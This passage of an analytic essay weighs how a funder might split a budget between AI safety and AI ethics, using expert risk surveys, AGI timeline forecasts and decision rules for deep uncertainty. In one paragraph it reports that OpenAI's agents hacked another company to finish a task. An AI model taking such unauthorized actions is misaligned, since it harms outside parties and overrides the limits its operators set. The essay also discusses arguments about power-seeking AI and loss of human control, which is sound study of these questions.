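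Shulman and Thornley take this objection seriously. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots" because it would require governments to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't adopt policies that voters reject.

They reply that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on future generations. Their $646 billion estimate includes only American lives, and about 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. They also don't think the danger is tiny. Relying mainly on published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

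AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the program's cost. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Acting on such a small change in probability doesn't commit a government to paying for every remote possibility, because the loss it would prevent is finite. Governments use the same arithmetic when they pay for safer roads, which change each driver's risk only slightly.

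When the possible loss is limited, a small probability of catastrophe has only a small effect on how the budget should be divided. In the running model, safety gets 1 percent of the budget when *p* is 0.1 percent. In Jones's model, lowering the assumed risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the best level of spending to zero, even with the cost of ten years counted as one.

The objection does succeed against a funder whose figure of 50 comes mostly from counting people who don't exist yet. That funder can accept that remote possibilities should dominate the budget, or can limit how much weight those possibilities get. Either way, the funder should say who is counted, because including all possible future people could make the figure millions of times larger.

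### Justice to people harmed now

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* notes that ethics researchers have put fairness and accountability first. Many of them would object to the running model itself, because it adds up benefits regardless of who gets them or who caused the harm. If someone lost a job because of biased software, she has a right to a remedy, and the chance of saving other people from a future disaster doesn't cancel that right.

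This is true of whoever wronged her. A company that sold the software, or a government that used it, should pay what it owes before it decides how to divide its AI budget. A foundation that had no part in the harm doesn't owe her the remedy in the same way. It may still want to help her, but it has to weigh her needs against those of other people it could help.

A foundation can give extra weight to people who are already badly off. If it counts ethics work double, the 5 in the formula becomes 10, and the safety share falls from 50 to 33 percent when *p* is 10 percent and from 83 to 71 percent when *p* is 50 percent. In the most extreme version, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, only the welfare of the worst-off person counts. Growiec and Prettner include this principle among the goals an advanced AI might have. Even under this principle, some money would still go to safety, because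 a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the worst-off too.

The funder could also guarantee ethics a minimum share and use the formula only when it gives ethics more. With a minimum of 30 percent, nothing changes when *p* is 10 percent, because ethics already gets half. When *p* is 50 percent, ethics gets 30 percent instead of 17. By the model's measure, this is equivalent to cutting her whole budget by 5 percent, a modest loss for someone who takes the claims of justice seriously but also expects a catastrophe. Guaranteeing ethics half the money would be equivalent to a cut of about 22 percent.

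## How do the chance and the date of catastrophic AGI change the division?

The formula for the safety share depends on *p* but doesn't account for when catastrophic AGI would arrive. Experts' estimates of the danger range from almost zero to near certainty. A funder who chooses a value for *p* still has to consider whether a safety project would finish in time to help.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

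Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have asked AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round it was 2042, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of fast progress.

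The median researcher in that round put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was 1 percent and the 75th was 25 percent. Using these as values of *p* in the running model gives a safety share of 9 percent at the lower estimate and 71 percent at the higher. Half of the researchers gave estimates that would put the share outside this range.

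The survey, however, asked how likely a disaster is given whatever safety work people end up doing, whereas *p* is the chance without that work. Someone who expects safety work to prevent half of the possible disasters, and still sees a 10 percent chance of one, has a *p* of 20 percent. Their safety share is therefore 67 percent, rather than the 50 percent that a *p* of 10 percent would give.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a narrower disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These estimates exclude a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, which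 many safety researchers fear.

Other surveys define catastrophe so broadly that it includes harms that AI ethics addresses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but $100 billion in losses or very severe damage to privacy was enough to count as a catastrophe. A funder who used these figures for *p* would count some present harms as reasons to fund safety.

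The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 survey in which the same institute asked about human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. When the institute asked for odds of 1 in some number, and listed the odds of other events for comparison, the median was 750,000 times lower. People whose answers change that much with the format probably don't have a firm estimate.

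Insiders at AI companies are often more worried than the median researcher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*.

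Many people who take the danger of catastrophic AGI seriously worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. These answers are a poor guide to how to divide money and attention, though, because even a small chance of extinction can justify a large budget.

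### Why do experts disagree?

Some of the disagreement is about what advanced AI will be like. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated, and tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

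Respondents in the "tool" cluster also knew less about safety research. In the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the usual term for Häggström's point that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources. Field suggests teaching the basic concepts first. That might well raise concern, but the survey can't show that it would, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship.

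Knowing the concept doesn't oblige anyone to accept it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe runs together three claims:

- Power would help an AI achieve most goals.
- Many AIs will therefore seek power.
- They will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control.

Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it's much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter to Thorstad too. Likewise, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone.

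Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument mathematically. They proved that, in certain simple models, a machine does best under most possible goals by keeping its options open, and a machine that has been switched off has no options left. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces being switched off with entering Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the machine can never leave. By Turner's way of counting, most goals are now best served by going to Dreamland. If that's right, engineers have an easy fix. But if any sensible machine would see that all those states amount to the same thing, we can't learn much about what a machine will do by counting its options.

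We also can't work out which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. There are far more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her, yet most people who stop would help.

These objections seem right about the theorems but less convincing about real systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. OpenAI's agents hacked another company last summer to solve a problem, and they probably could have explained why hacking is wrong. Still, hacking a company to finish a task is far less extreme than seizing permanent power over humanity, and nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

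So Thorstad gives a reason to lower *p*, though not to zero. A funder might put *p* at 20 percent because she sees an 80 percent chance of AGI and a 25 percent chance that it would be disastrous. If Thorstad persuades her to cut the 25 percent to 5 percent, *p* falls to 4 percent and the safety share drops from 67 to 29 percent. Thorstad likewise concludes that doubts about speculative threats make work on other problems relatively more attractive.

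### When might AGI arrive?

The newest evidence on timing comes from inside the AI companies. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and an automated researcher would not necessarily be AGI, but it could bring AGI closer.

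*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The paper tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028, AI will complete research projects that take people months.

Forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the group's dates slightly earlier. After METR's report, a further update said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked likely in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives superintelligence in 2027 a substantial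 chance, though below 50 percent, and suspects that some people are overreacting.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have been looking at the wrong data. Benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Records of how OpenAI and Google staff really use AI show it managing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and the gap is growing. METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with these records. If most of the work of building AGI is messy, Naam's evidence is the better guide to when AGI will arrive.

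Published dates for AGI differ partly because they rest on different definitions, so anyone using one should check what it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a date 69 years later for the automation of all jobs than for machines that outdo people at every task. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, and 22 percent answered that it already had, according to PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

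### Will a safety project finish in time?

Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate *r*, so that an *r* of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance in each year that it hasn't yet come. A safety project takes *D* years and helps only if it finishes before AGI arrives. Suppose also that its results are useless after 20 years, either because they're out of date or because other people would have done the work by then. The project pays off if AGI arrives between year *D* and year 20, and the probability of that is

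exp(−*rD*) − exp(−20*r*)

The first term is the chance that AGI hasn't arrived when the project ends, and the second is the chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years.

| Rate *r* | Median wait for AGI | One-year project pays off | Five-year project pays off | Ten-year project pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 31% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.045 | 15 years | 55% | 39% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 77% | 47% | 23% |
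| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 74% | 22% | 5% |

The second row roughly matches the AI Impacts date of 2042, and the last is closer to what the most alarmed forecasters expect.

For quick projects, an earlier AGI date is mostly a reason to give safety more money. A five-year project, however, is about as likely to be useful when AGI is probably decades away as when it is probably two or three years away. It is most likely to be useful when AGI's arrival rate is about 0.09 per year, which leaves enough time to finish but not so much that the work goes to waste.

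The effect on the budget can be large. Say there's a 20 percent chance that AGI, once built, would be disastrous without safety work. If the funder can find only five-year safety projects, safety gets 32 percent of the budget in the running model at a rate of 0.02, 49 percent at 0.1 and 31 percent at 0.3. If she can find equally good one-year projects, safety's shares at those rates are 38, 61 and 60 percent. A funder who suddenly becomes convinced that AGI is two years away might therefore have to cut her safety budget, unless she can switch to faster projects.

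Slow projects can still be worth funding if they achieve more. At a rate of 0.1, a five-year project has to do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar as a one-year project to be the better choice. At 0.3, it has to do 3.3 times as much.

A funder who can't decide between the forecasters should average the chances of success, not the rates. If she thinks rates of 0.02 and 0.3 are equally likely, the average rate is 0.16, which would give a five-year project a 41 percent chance of paying off. But the project has a 23 percent chance at the lower rate, where it is probably too early, and a 22 percent chance at the higher rate, where it is probably too late, so its actual chance is about 23 percent. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A funder should therefore look for some projects that could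 help within months and others that would still be useful in fifteen years.

The model is crude. It gives an unfinished project no value, though people may still learn from one, and it keeps the rate constant, though the rate will rise if AI speeds up research. The 20-year limit also strongly affects the top row. Without it, a five-year project at a rate of 0.02 would have a 90 percent chance of being ready, and later arrival would be better for every project. The limit barely changes the bottom row, so the warning about slow projects holds for anyone who expects AGI very soon.

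### Is safety work better done early or late?

Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) that direct work tends to be better when the danger is close, because people struggle to foresee which research a distant problem will need. Other work is better done early, such as setting the direction of a field or recruiting people who will recruit others.

Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), gave a reason to concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes soon, even if it probably won't. If it comes late, many more people will have worked on safety by then, so today's contribution will matter less. Suppose the world will have spent $5 billion on safety if AGI comes early and $100 billion if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, another $1 million does 20 times as much good in the early case. Even if the early case has only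 a 10 percent chance, it accounts for more than two thirds of the expected benefit, provided the money can be used in time.

Cotton-Barratt then proposed to build a fuller model, which the Future of Life Institute funded as *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. The proposal recommended direct work on safety if human-level AI is close, and theory and training if it's distant. It also pointed out that long-term problems can wait, and more people may work on them later, whereas the chance to deal with a near-term problem soon passes. That was a good argument for AI ethics when AGI seemed decades away. It's weaker now, because some safety work may also have to happen now or not at all.

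Gan's model of timing inside an AI company covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At the start, the company puts 50 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger in each month is multiplied by exp(−*S*). Adding 0.69 to *S* therefore halves the danger in every later month.

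Spending early has two advantages. Knowledge gained in the second month protects people for sixteen more months, compared with two for knowledge gained in the sixteenth. Computing power is also worth less to customers early on, when the models are weaker. In Gan's main scenario, customers give up about two average months' worth of services, and the company spends more of the freed computing power early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent or, if it starts at 25 percent, to 14 percent. The starting figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results depend on that group's judgments and aren't evidence that the danger is so high.

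The extra computing power can come from customers or from research on more capable AI. Slowing that research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research would release when it finished. If customers could use all of that power at once, it is better to take the extra power from them. If they could use little of it, some should come from capability research too. Gan puts the break-even point at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the research ends. The choice also depends on how much the company already spends on research. One company's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending did not go to serving paying customers. At that level, capability research is the better source regardless of the later customer share.

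A company can pay for alignment research by cutting its spending on products or capability research, both of which are much larger than its fairness team. If it cuts the fairness team instead, it has chosen to protect that spending. A foundation doesn't have this choice because it has no products or capability research to cut.

Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, but Ord's point about near-sightedness gives reason to doubt this. The assumption is reasonable over 18 months but not over 20 years, so a foundation that expects catastrophic AGI to be far off has more reason to train people than to study the flaws of particular models.

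### Should a funder wait until she knows more?

Suppose a funder thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2 percent or 38 percent. If she has to spend now, she should use the average, 20 percent, and give safety 67 percent of her budget. If she could first find out which figure is right, she would give safety 17 percent in the low case and 79 percent in the high case. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and in the running model it is worth about as much here as a 15 percent larger budget.

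If delay makes her money more than about 13 percent less effective, she should spend it now. When the arrival rate is 0.1, starting a one-year safety project a year late lowers its chance of helping from 77 to 68 percent, a relative fall of about 11 percent. When the rate is 0.3, the relative fall is 26 percent. So waiting a year for a definite answer might barely be worthwhile at the lower rate, and clearly isn't at the higher one.

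She can still spend some of the money today. Whatever she learns, safety will get at least 17 percent and ethics at least 21 percent, so she can spend those amounts now and hold back the other 62 percent. She keeps nearly all the benefit of learning, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the delayed money loses less than about a fifth of its effectiveness.

The bigger problem is that she is unlikely to get a definite answer. If a year of waiting brings only a clue that is right four times out of five, the value of waiting drops from 15 percent of the budget to about 4 percent. Most real clues about catastrophic AGI are probably weaker than that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, so forecasters learned little from the year's results. Benchmark scores are also almost no evidence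 of whether an AGI would be disastrous, which is what people like Thorstad and Hubinger disagree about.

Large changes in a forecast don't necessarily mean that anyone is learning. The AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecast later and then earlier within a year, and a funder who had waited for each update would have moved her money back and forth. If *p* is high partly because AGI is close, waiting also does the most harm when the risk is greatest. She would do better to pay for evidence directly, such as tests of whether models seek power when given the chance, than to leave most of her budget unspent.

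### Ethics work has deadlines too

Ethics work often can't safely wait, although the argument for holding money back assumes it can. If biased software denies someone a mortgage this year, an audit in 2030 won't get them the house. Decisions to use software also become harder to reverse. Before a hospital buys software to rank patients by urgency, a critic may need only to persuade the purchasing committee. Five years later, the staff have trained on it, other systems depend on its output, and the hospital has a contract to honor.

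Laws also become harder to change once passed, and governments may write many of the important ones soon. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey estimated a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Adding a right to appeal against automated decisions may take a few months of advocacy while lawmakers are drafting AI rules, but reopening a finished law could take years.

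The arrival-rate model also applies to these deadlines. If the chance to influence a rule disappears at a rate of 15 percent a year, each year of delay makes the work about 14 percent less likely to succeed. That is a slightly bigger loss than for the one-year safety project when AGI arrives at a rate of 0.1.

A catastrophe could also cut short the benefits of slow ethics projects. The running model leaves out this loss because it gives ethics work the same value whether or not a catastrophe happens. If a law's benefits would be spread evenly over 20 years and the yearly chance of a disaster that kills the people it protects is 2 percent, about 18 percent of the benefits are lost on average. A funder who expects AGI soon should therefore favor quick results in ethics as well as in safety.

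## What if no probability can be trusted?

The running model needs a value for *p*, but experts' estimates differ so much that a funder may not trust any of them. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this situation, some of which require no probability. With constant returns, AI safety's share ranges from none of the budget to all of it, depending on the rule.

### Deep uncertainty

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. A funder with constant returns who used these as rough values of *p* would give everything to ethics at 0.1 percent and everything to safety at 25 percent.

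Lohn thinks the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, depending on the other three sides. Someone who answers 1 in 3, the proportion on the visible sides, is guessing reasonably, but the number doesn't show how little they know. Likewise, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may have plenty of evidence for and against it, or almost none.

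Under deep uncertainty, no single probability can be defended well enough to act on. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) uses a definition from operations research, in which people can list what might happen but can't rank the possibilities by likelihood. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how a system works and how to value the results. Catastrophic AGI seems to meet all these criteria, since experts disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power, how likely disaster is, and how much future generations matter.

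So far, forecasters' track records give funders little basis for choosing between those who are worried about long-term risks and those who are not. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 contest among 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). By the time of the report, the answers to 38 of the contest's 172 questions were known. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

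Some philosophers would still tell her to pick a number. Mogensen and Thorstad quote John Broome's advice on climate policy to make the best guess you can and maximize expected value. They object that the best choice under one guess may be terrible under other guesses that also fit the evidence. In the running model with constant returns, if she guesses 11 percent, she gives the whole budget to safety. If the right figure is 0.1 percent, that money does a hundredth of the good it would have done in ethics.

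### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice in hindsight would have achieved. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let *s* again be the safety share, and assume constant returns. If catastrophic AGI is coming, the best choice is all safety, worth 50. Each unit the funder gives to ethics instead yields 45 less, so her regret is 45(1 − *s*). If it isn't coming, the best choice is all ethics, worth 5, and her regret is 5*s*.

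| Safety share | Regret if catastrophic AGI is coming | Regret if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-case regret is lowest when the two regrets are equal, which happens when safety gets 90 percent of the budget. Giving safety the other 10 percent as well makes little difference, because the worst-case regret is then still only 5.

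The economist Charles Manski has done much to revive the rule. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who knows how well an existing treatment works but knows only the best and worst that a new one could do. The share that should get the new treatment is

(best case − existing treatment) / (best case − worst case)

With ethics as the existing treatment and safety as the new one, this is (50 − 5) / (50 − 0), or 90 percent.

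Manski's case for dividing people between treatments starts with an imaginary disease that kills everyone it infects. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. If they give everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half will live. Manski thinks a reasonable person could choose either policy, but splitting prevents doctors from giving everyone the wrong treatment.

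The rule also treats the two kinds of mistake alike. Planners usually keep the existing treatment until someone proves that the new one is better. Manski says this practice has no general justification. People who want proof that catastrophic AGI is coming before they fund any safety work likewise assume that wasting money on safety is worse than failing to prevent a disaster.

A planner can also update the split as results arrive. In one of Manski's examples, a school district knows that its pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average, but knows only that the average under a new summer program would be between 0 and 4. It first enrolls 32.5 percent of pupils in the program, and as good results come in, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. A safety funder learns much less from her results, because nobody can observe a disaster that research prevented. But she may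 learn that safety work can't achieve as much as she hoped. If the best case for safety work fell from 50 to 20, its share would fall to 75 percent.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change how the budget is divided. Suppose the funder could also pay for a program to speed up the use of AI agents in public services. Each unit is worth 10 if catastrophic AGI isn't coming and -50 if it is. Under minimax regret, this program gets no funding. But it raises the best possible result without catastrophic AGI from 5 to 10, which increases the possible regret in that case, so the safety share falls from 90 to 80 percent. It seems odd that a rejected program should move a tenth of the budget from safety to ethics.

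Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this kind of dependence as characteristic of people who perceive ambiguity. That may describe how such people choose, but it doesn't give a funder a reason to let bad proposals influence her. She would have to decide which options to list before using the rule, and an advocate could change the result by adding another.

I think the more serious problem for AI funding is that the rule ignores how likely each case is.

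Under this rule, a funder who considered catastrophic AGI barely possible would still give safety 90 percent. If *p* were really 1 percent, her money would achieve 0.95 per unit instead of the 5 it would have achieved had she given it all to ethics. The rule is also more vulnerable than expected value to stories of enormous disasters, because it doesn't discount them for being improbable.

She can reduce this problem by applying the rule to the experts' estimates instead of to bare possibilities. If *p* is 25 percent, a unit of safety work is worth 12.5, so her regret is 7.5(1 − *s*). If *p* is 0.1 percent, a unit is worth 0.05, and her regret is 4.95*s*. A safety share of 60 percent minimizes her largest possible regret. This version uses some information about likelihood, but the result depends on which experts she considers credible enough to set the ends of the range.

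### Maximin

Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. In the running model, it recommends opposite things depending on what the funder counts.

Suppose she counts only what her money achieves, which is 5 + 45*s* if catastrophic AGI is coming and 5(1 − *s*) if it isn't. The second amount is never larger than the first, so the worst case is that catastrophic AGI isn't coming and her safety money does nothing. She does best in that case by giving everything to ethics (*s* = 0).

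Now suppose she counts how well the world does overall, and a catastrophe lowers the total by 1,000. If catastrophic AGI is coming, the total is −995 when she gives everything to ethics and −950 when she gives everything to safety. If it isn't coming, the total is between 0 and 5. The world with catastrophic AGI is worse whatever she does, so only that world affects her choice, and she should set *s* to 1. This holds for any catastrophe that lowers the total by more than 50, the most her budget could achieve.

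Both sides of the dispute argue roughly this way. A donor who wants to be sure of helping someone considers the worst case for her own money, while a donor who says we can't gamble with extinction considers the worst case for the world. Minimax regret avoids this ambiguity because it compares choices within the same world, so the 1,000 cancels out.

Maximin guarantees a minimum result without relying on anyone's forecast. Its main fault is that it ignores likelihood. A funder who uses it and counts only her own achievements would not fund safety even if *p* were 99 percent, and one who counts total outcomes would not fund ethics even if *p* were one in a billion.

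Even the formal case for maximin weakens when one world is always worse. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that if some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, the principles that normally single out maximin also allow a person to ignore those states. A funder who counts total outcomes and accepts these principles therefore doesn't have to give everything to safety.

### Averaging the estimates

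A funder who doesn't trust any one expert could combine their estimates. The plain average of 0.1 and 25 percent is about 12.6 percent. With constant returns, this is above the 10 percent threshold, so the whole budget goes to safety.

Averaging the estimates with any set of weights produces a single probability, which brings her back to expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that some rules for deep uncertainty implicitly do the same. A rule that favors whatever does well on "most" of the plausible estimates needs a way to count them, which may amount to assigning weights.

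The case for averaging is that groups often forecast better than individuals. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. That evidence comes from short-term questions, though, and it concerns the median, which equals the average only reliably when there are two estimates. With many estimates, a few very high ones can raise the average well above the median.

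How she combines the estimates can determine where the whole budget goes. Lohn describes logarithmic pooling, a method for experts who have assessed the same evidence differently. For two equally weighted experts, it multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Odds of about 1 to 999 and 1 to 3 combine to a probability of about 1.8 percent, and at that probability the whole budget goes to ethics. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense as a compromise between such experts, while the plain average makes more sense if she thinks one group is right but can't tell which.

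The choice also depends on the weights. With plain averaging, she should fund safety if she gives the concerned group a weight of at least 40 percent, and ethics otherwise. Someone who didn't trust a single value of *p* may not trust a single weight either.

### A separate budget for each outlook

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, instead put substantial money behind each of several worldviews it found plausible. *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by its co-founder Karnofsky, defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving.

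AI ethics and AI safety fit this description fairly well, because their supporters disagree about more than *p*. In the study that Lohn cites, the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust. A funder unsure how far to trust such arguments could give the supporters of each outlook a budget and let them choose their own grants.

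Part of Karnofsky's case relies on diminishing returns. With ten worldviews, a tenth of the budget might appear to do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. If giving any worldview ten times as much money only doubles the good it does, putting the whole budget into the best one achieves 10 units, while dividing it equally achieves 14. The argument fails if returns are constant, and Karnofsky says it also fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

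The other part is about fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would have it, they might agree that anyone who became very rich should support the others' causes too. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain a great deal. Karnofsky doesn't recommend the approach even to someone who gives $100,000 a year, because a gift of that size won't run into diminishing returns.

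Coefficient Giving's newer account, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more weight on the claim that some values have no common scale. The foundation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't achieve the most good by any single standard. A funder who found the outlooks behind ethics and safety equally credible would give each half her budget, even if the 50 and the 5 in the running model were different.

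Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can waste opportunities. Suppose another $1 million would achieve 8 units of good in ethics this year but only 4 next year, when there are fewer good proposals. In safety, it would achieve 3 this year and 6 next year. If $1 million moves from the safety budget to the ethics budget this year and back next year, ethics gains 4 units and safety gains 3. Because both gain, nobody has to decide how a unit of good in ethics compares with a unit in safety.

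Sempere considers trading between budgets a hack because the terms would depend on how well each side bargains. Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of the two causes directly, but admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. Until they improve, loans between budgets seem a sensible way to keep the approach and remove much of the waste.

### Doubt about values

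Funders may also disagree about whose welfare counts. Suppose two of them put *p* at 5 percent. One counts only people alive today, so a unit of safety work is worth 50 if catastrophic AGI is coming, and 2.5 on average. The other also counts future generations, which raises these figures to, say, 5,000 and 250. A unit of ethics work is worth 5 to both. With constant returns, the first should give everything to ethics and the second everything to safety, and no new evidence about AI would settle their disagreement.

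A single funder may be torn between the same two views. Say she has 80 percent confidence that only living people count and 20 percent that future people count too. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and William MacAskill and others have proposed treating it much like uncertainty about facts. In this approach, called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the funder scores each option under each moral view, multiplies each score by her confidence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A unit of safety work scores 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 250, or 52, so she should give everything to safety.

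The view with the largest numbers tends to determine the result, even if she thinks it's probably wrong. Here, the whole budget would go to safety if she were just over 1 percent confident that future people count. The method also needs a common scale for the two views, and Coefficient Giving doubts that one exists. Someone who thinks the victims of a biased algorithm have a right to redress may have no idea how many future lives that right is worth.

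Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the funder's confidence in it, so of 100 delegates, 80 might care only about living people and 20 also about future people. The delegates bargain and then vote. If the majority won, AI ethics would get the whole budget. If a randomly chosen delegate decided whenever talks failed, AI safety would have a 20 percent chance of getting the whole budget in that case. The delegates could instead agree to give AI safety 20 percent of the budget, which both sides would prefer to the lottery if returns diminish.

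A moral parliament prevents a view from winning just because it involves large numbers, and it needs no common scale for comparing views. But the outcome depends on the voting rules, and nobody has shown which rules are right. Sempere's complaint about bargaining also applies, since a moral view shouldn't get more money because its imaginary delegates negotiate well.

Minimax regret can also cover doubt about values, if those values can be compared on a common scale. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, applies it to climate policy when both the climate models and the weight on future generations are deeply uncertain. In the running model, allowing for the possibility that safety work is worth 5,000 raises the safety share from 90 to 99.9 percent. Like expected choiceworthiness, the rule then follows the view with the highest stakes.

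### Where the rules agree

The table shows the share that goes to safety under each rule for handling doubt about facts, assuming constant returns. For rules that rely on experts' estimates, those estimates are 0.1 and 25 percent.

| Rule | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, using no probabilities | 90% |
| Minimax regret across the two estimates | 60% |
| Maximin, counting what the money achieves | 0% |
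| Maximin, counting total outcomes | 100% |
| Expected value, using the plain average | 100% |
| Expected value, using logarithmic pooling | 0% |
| Separate budgets for two equally credible outlooks | 50% |

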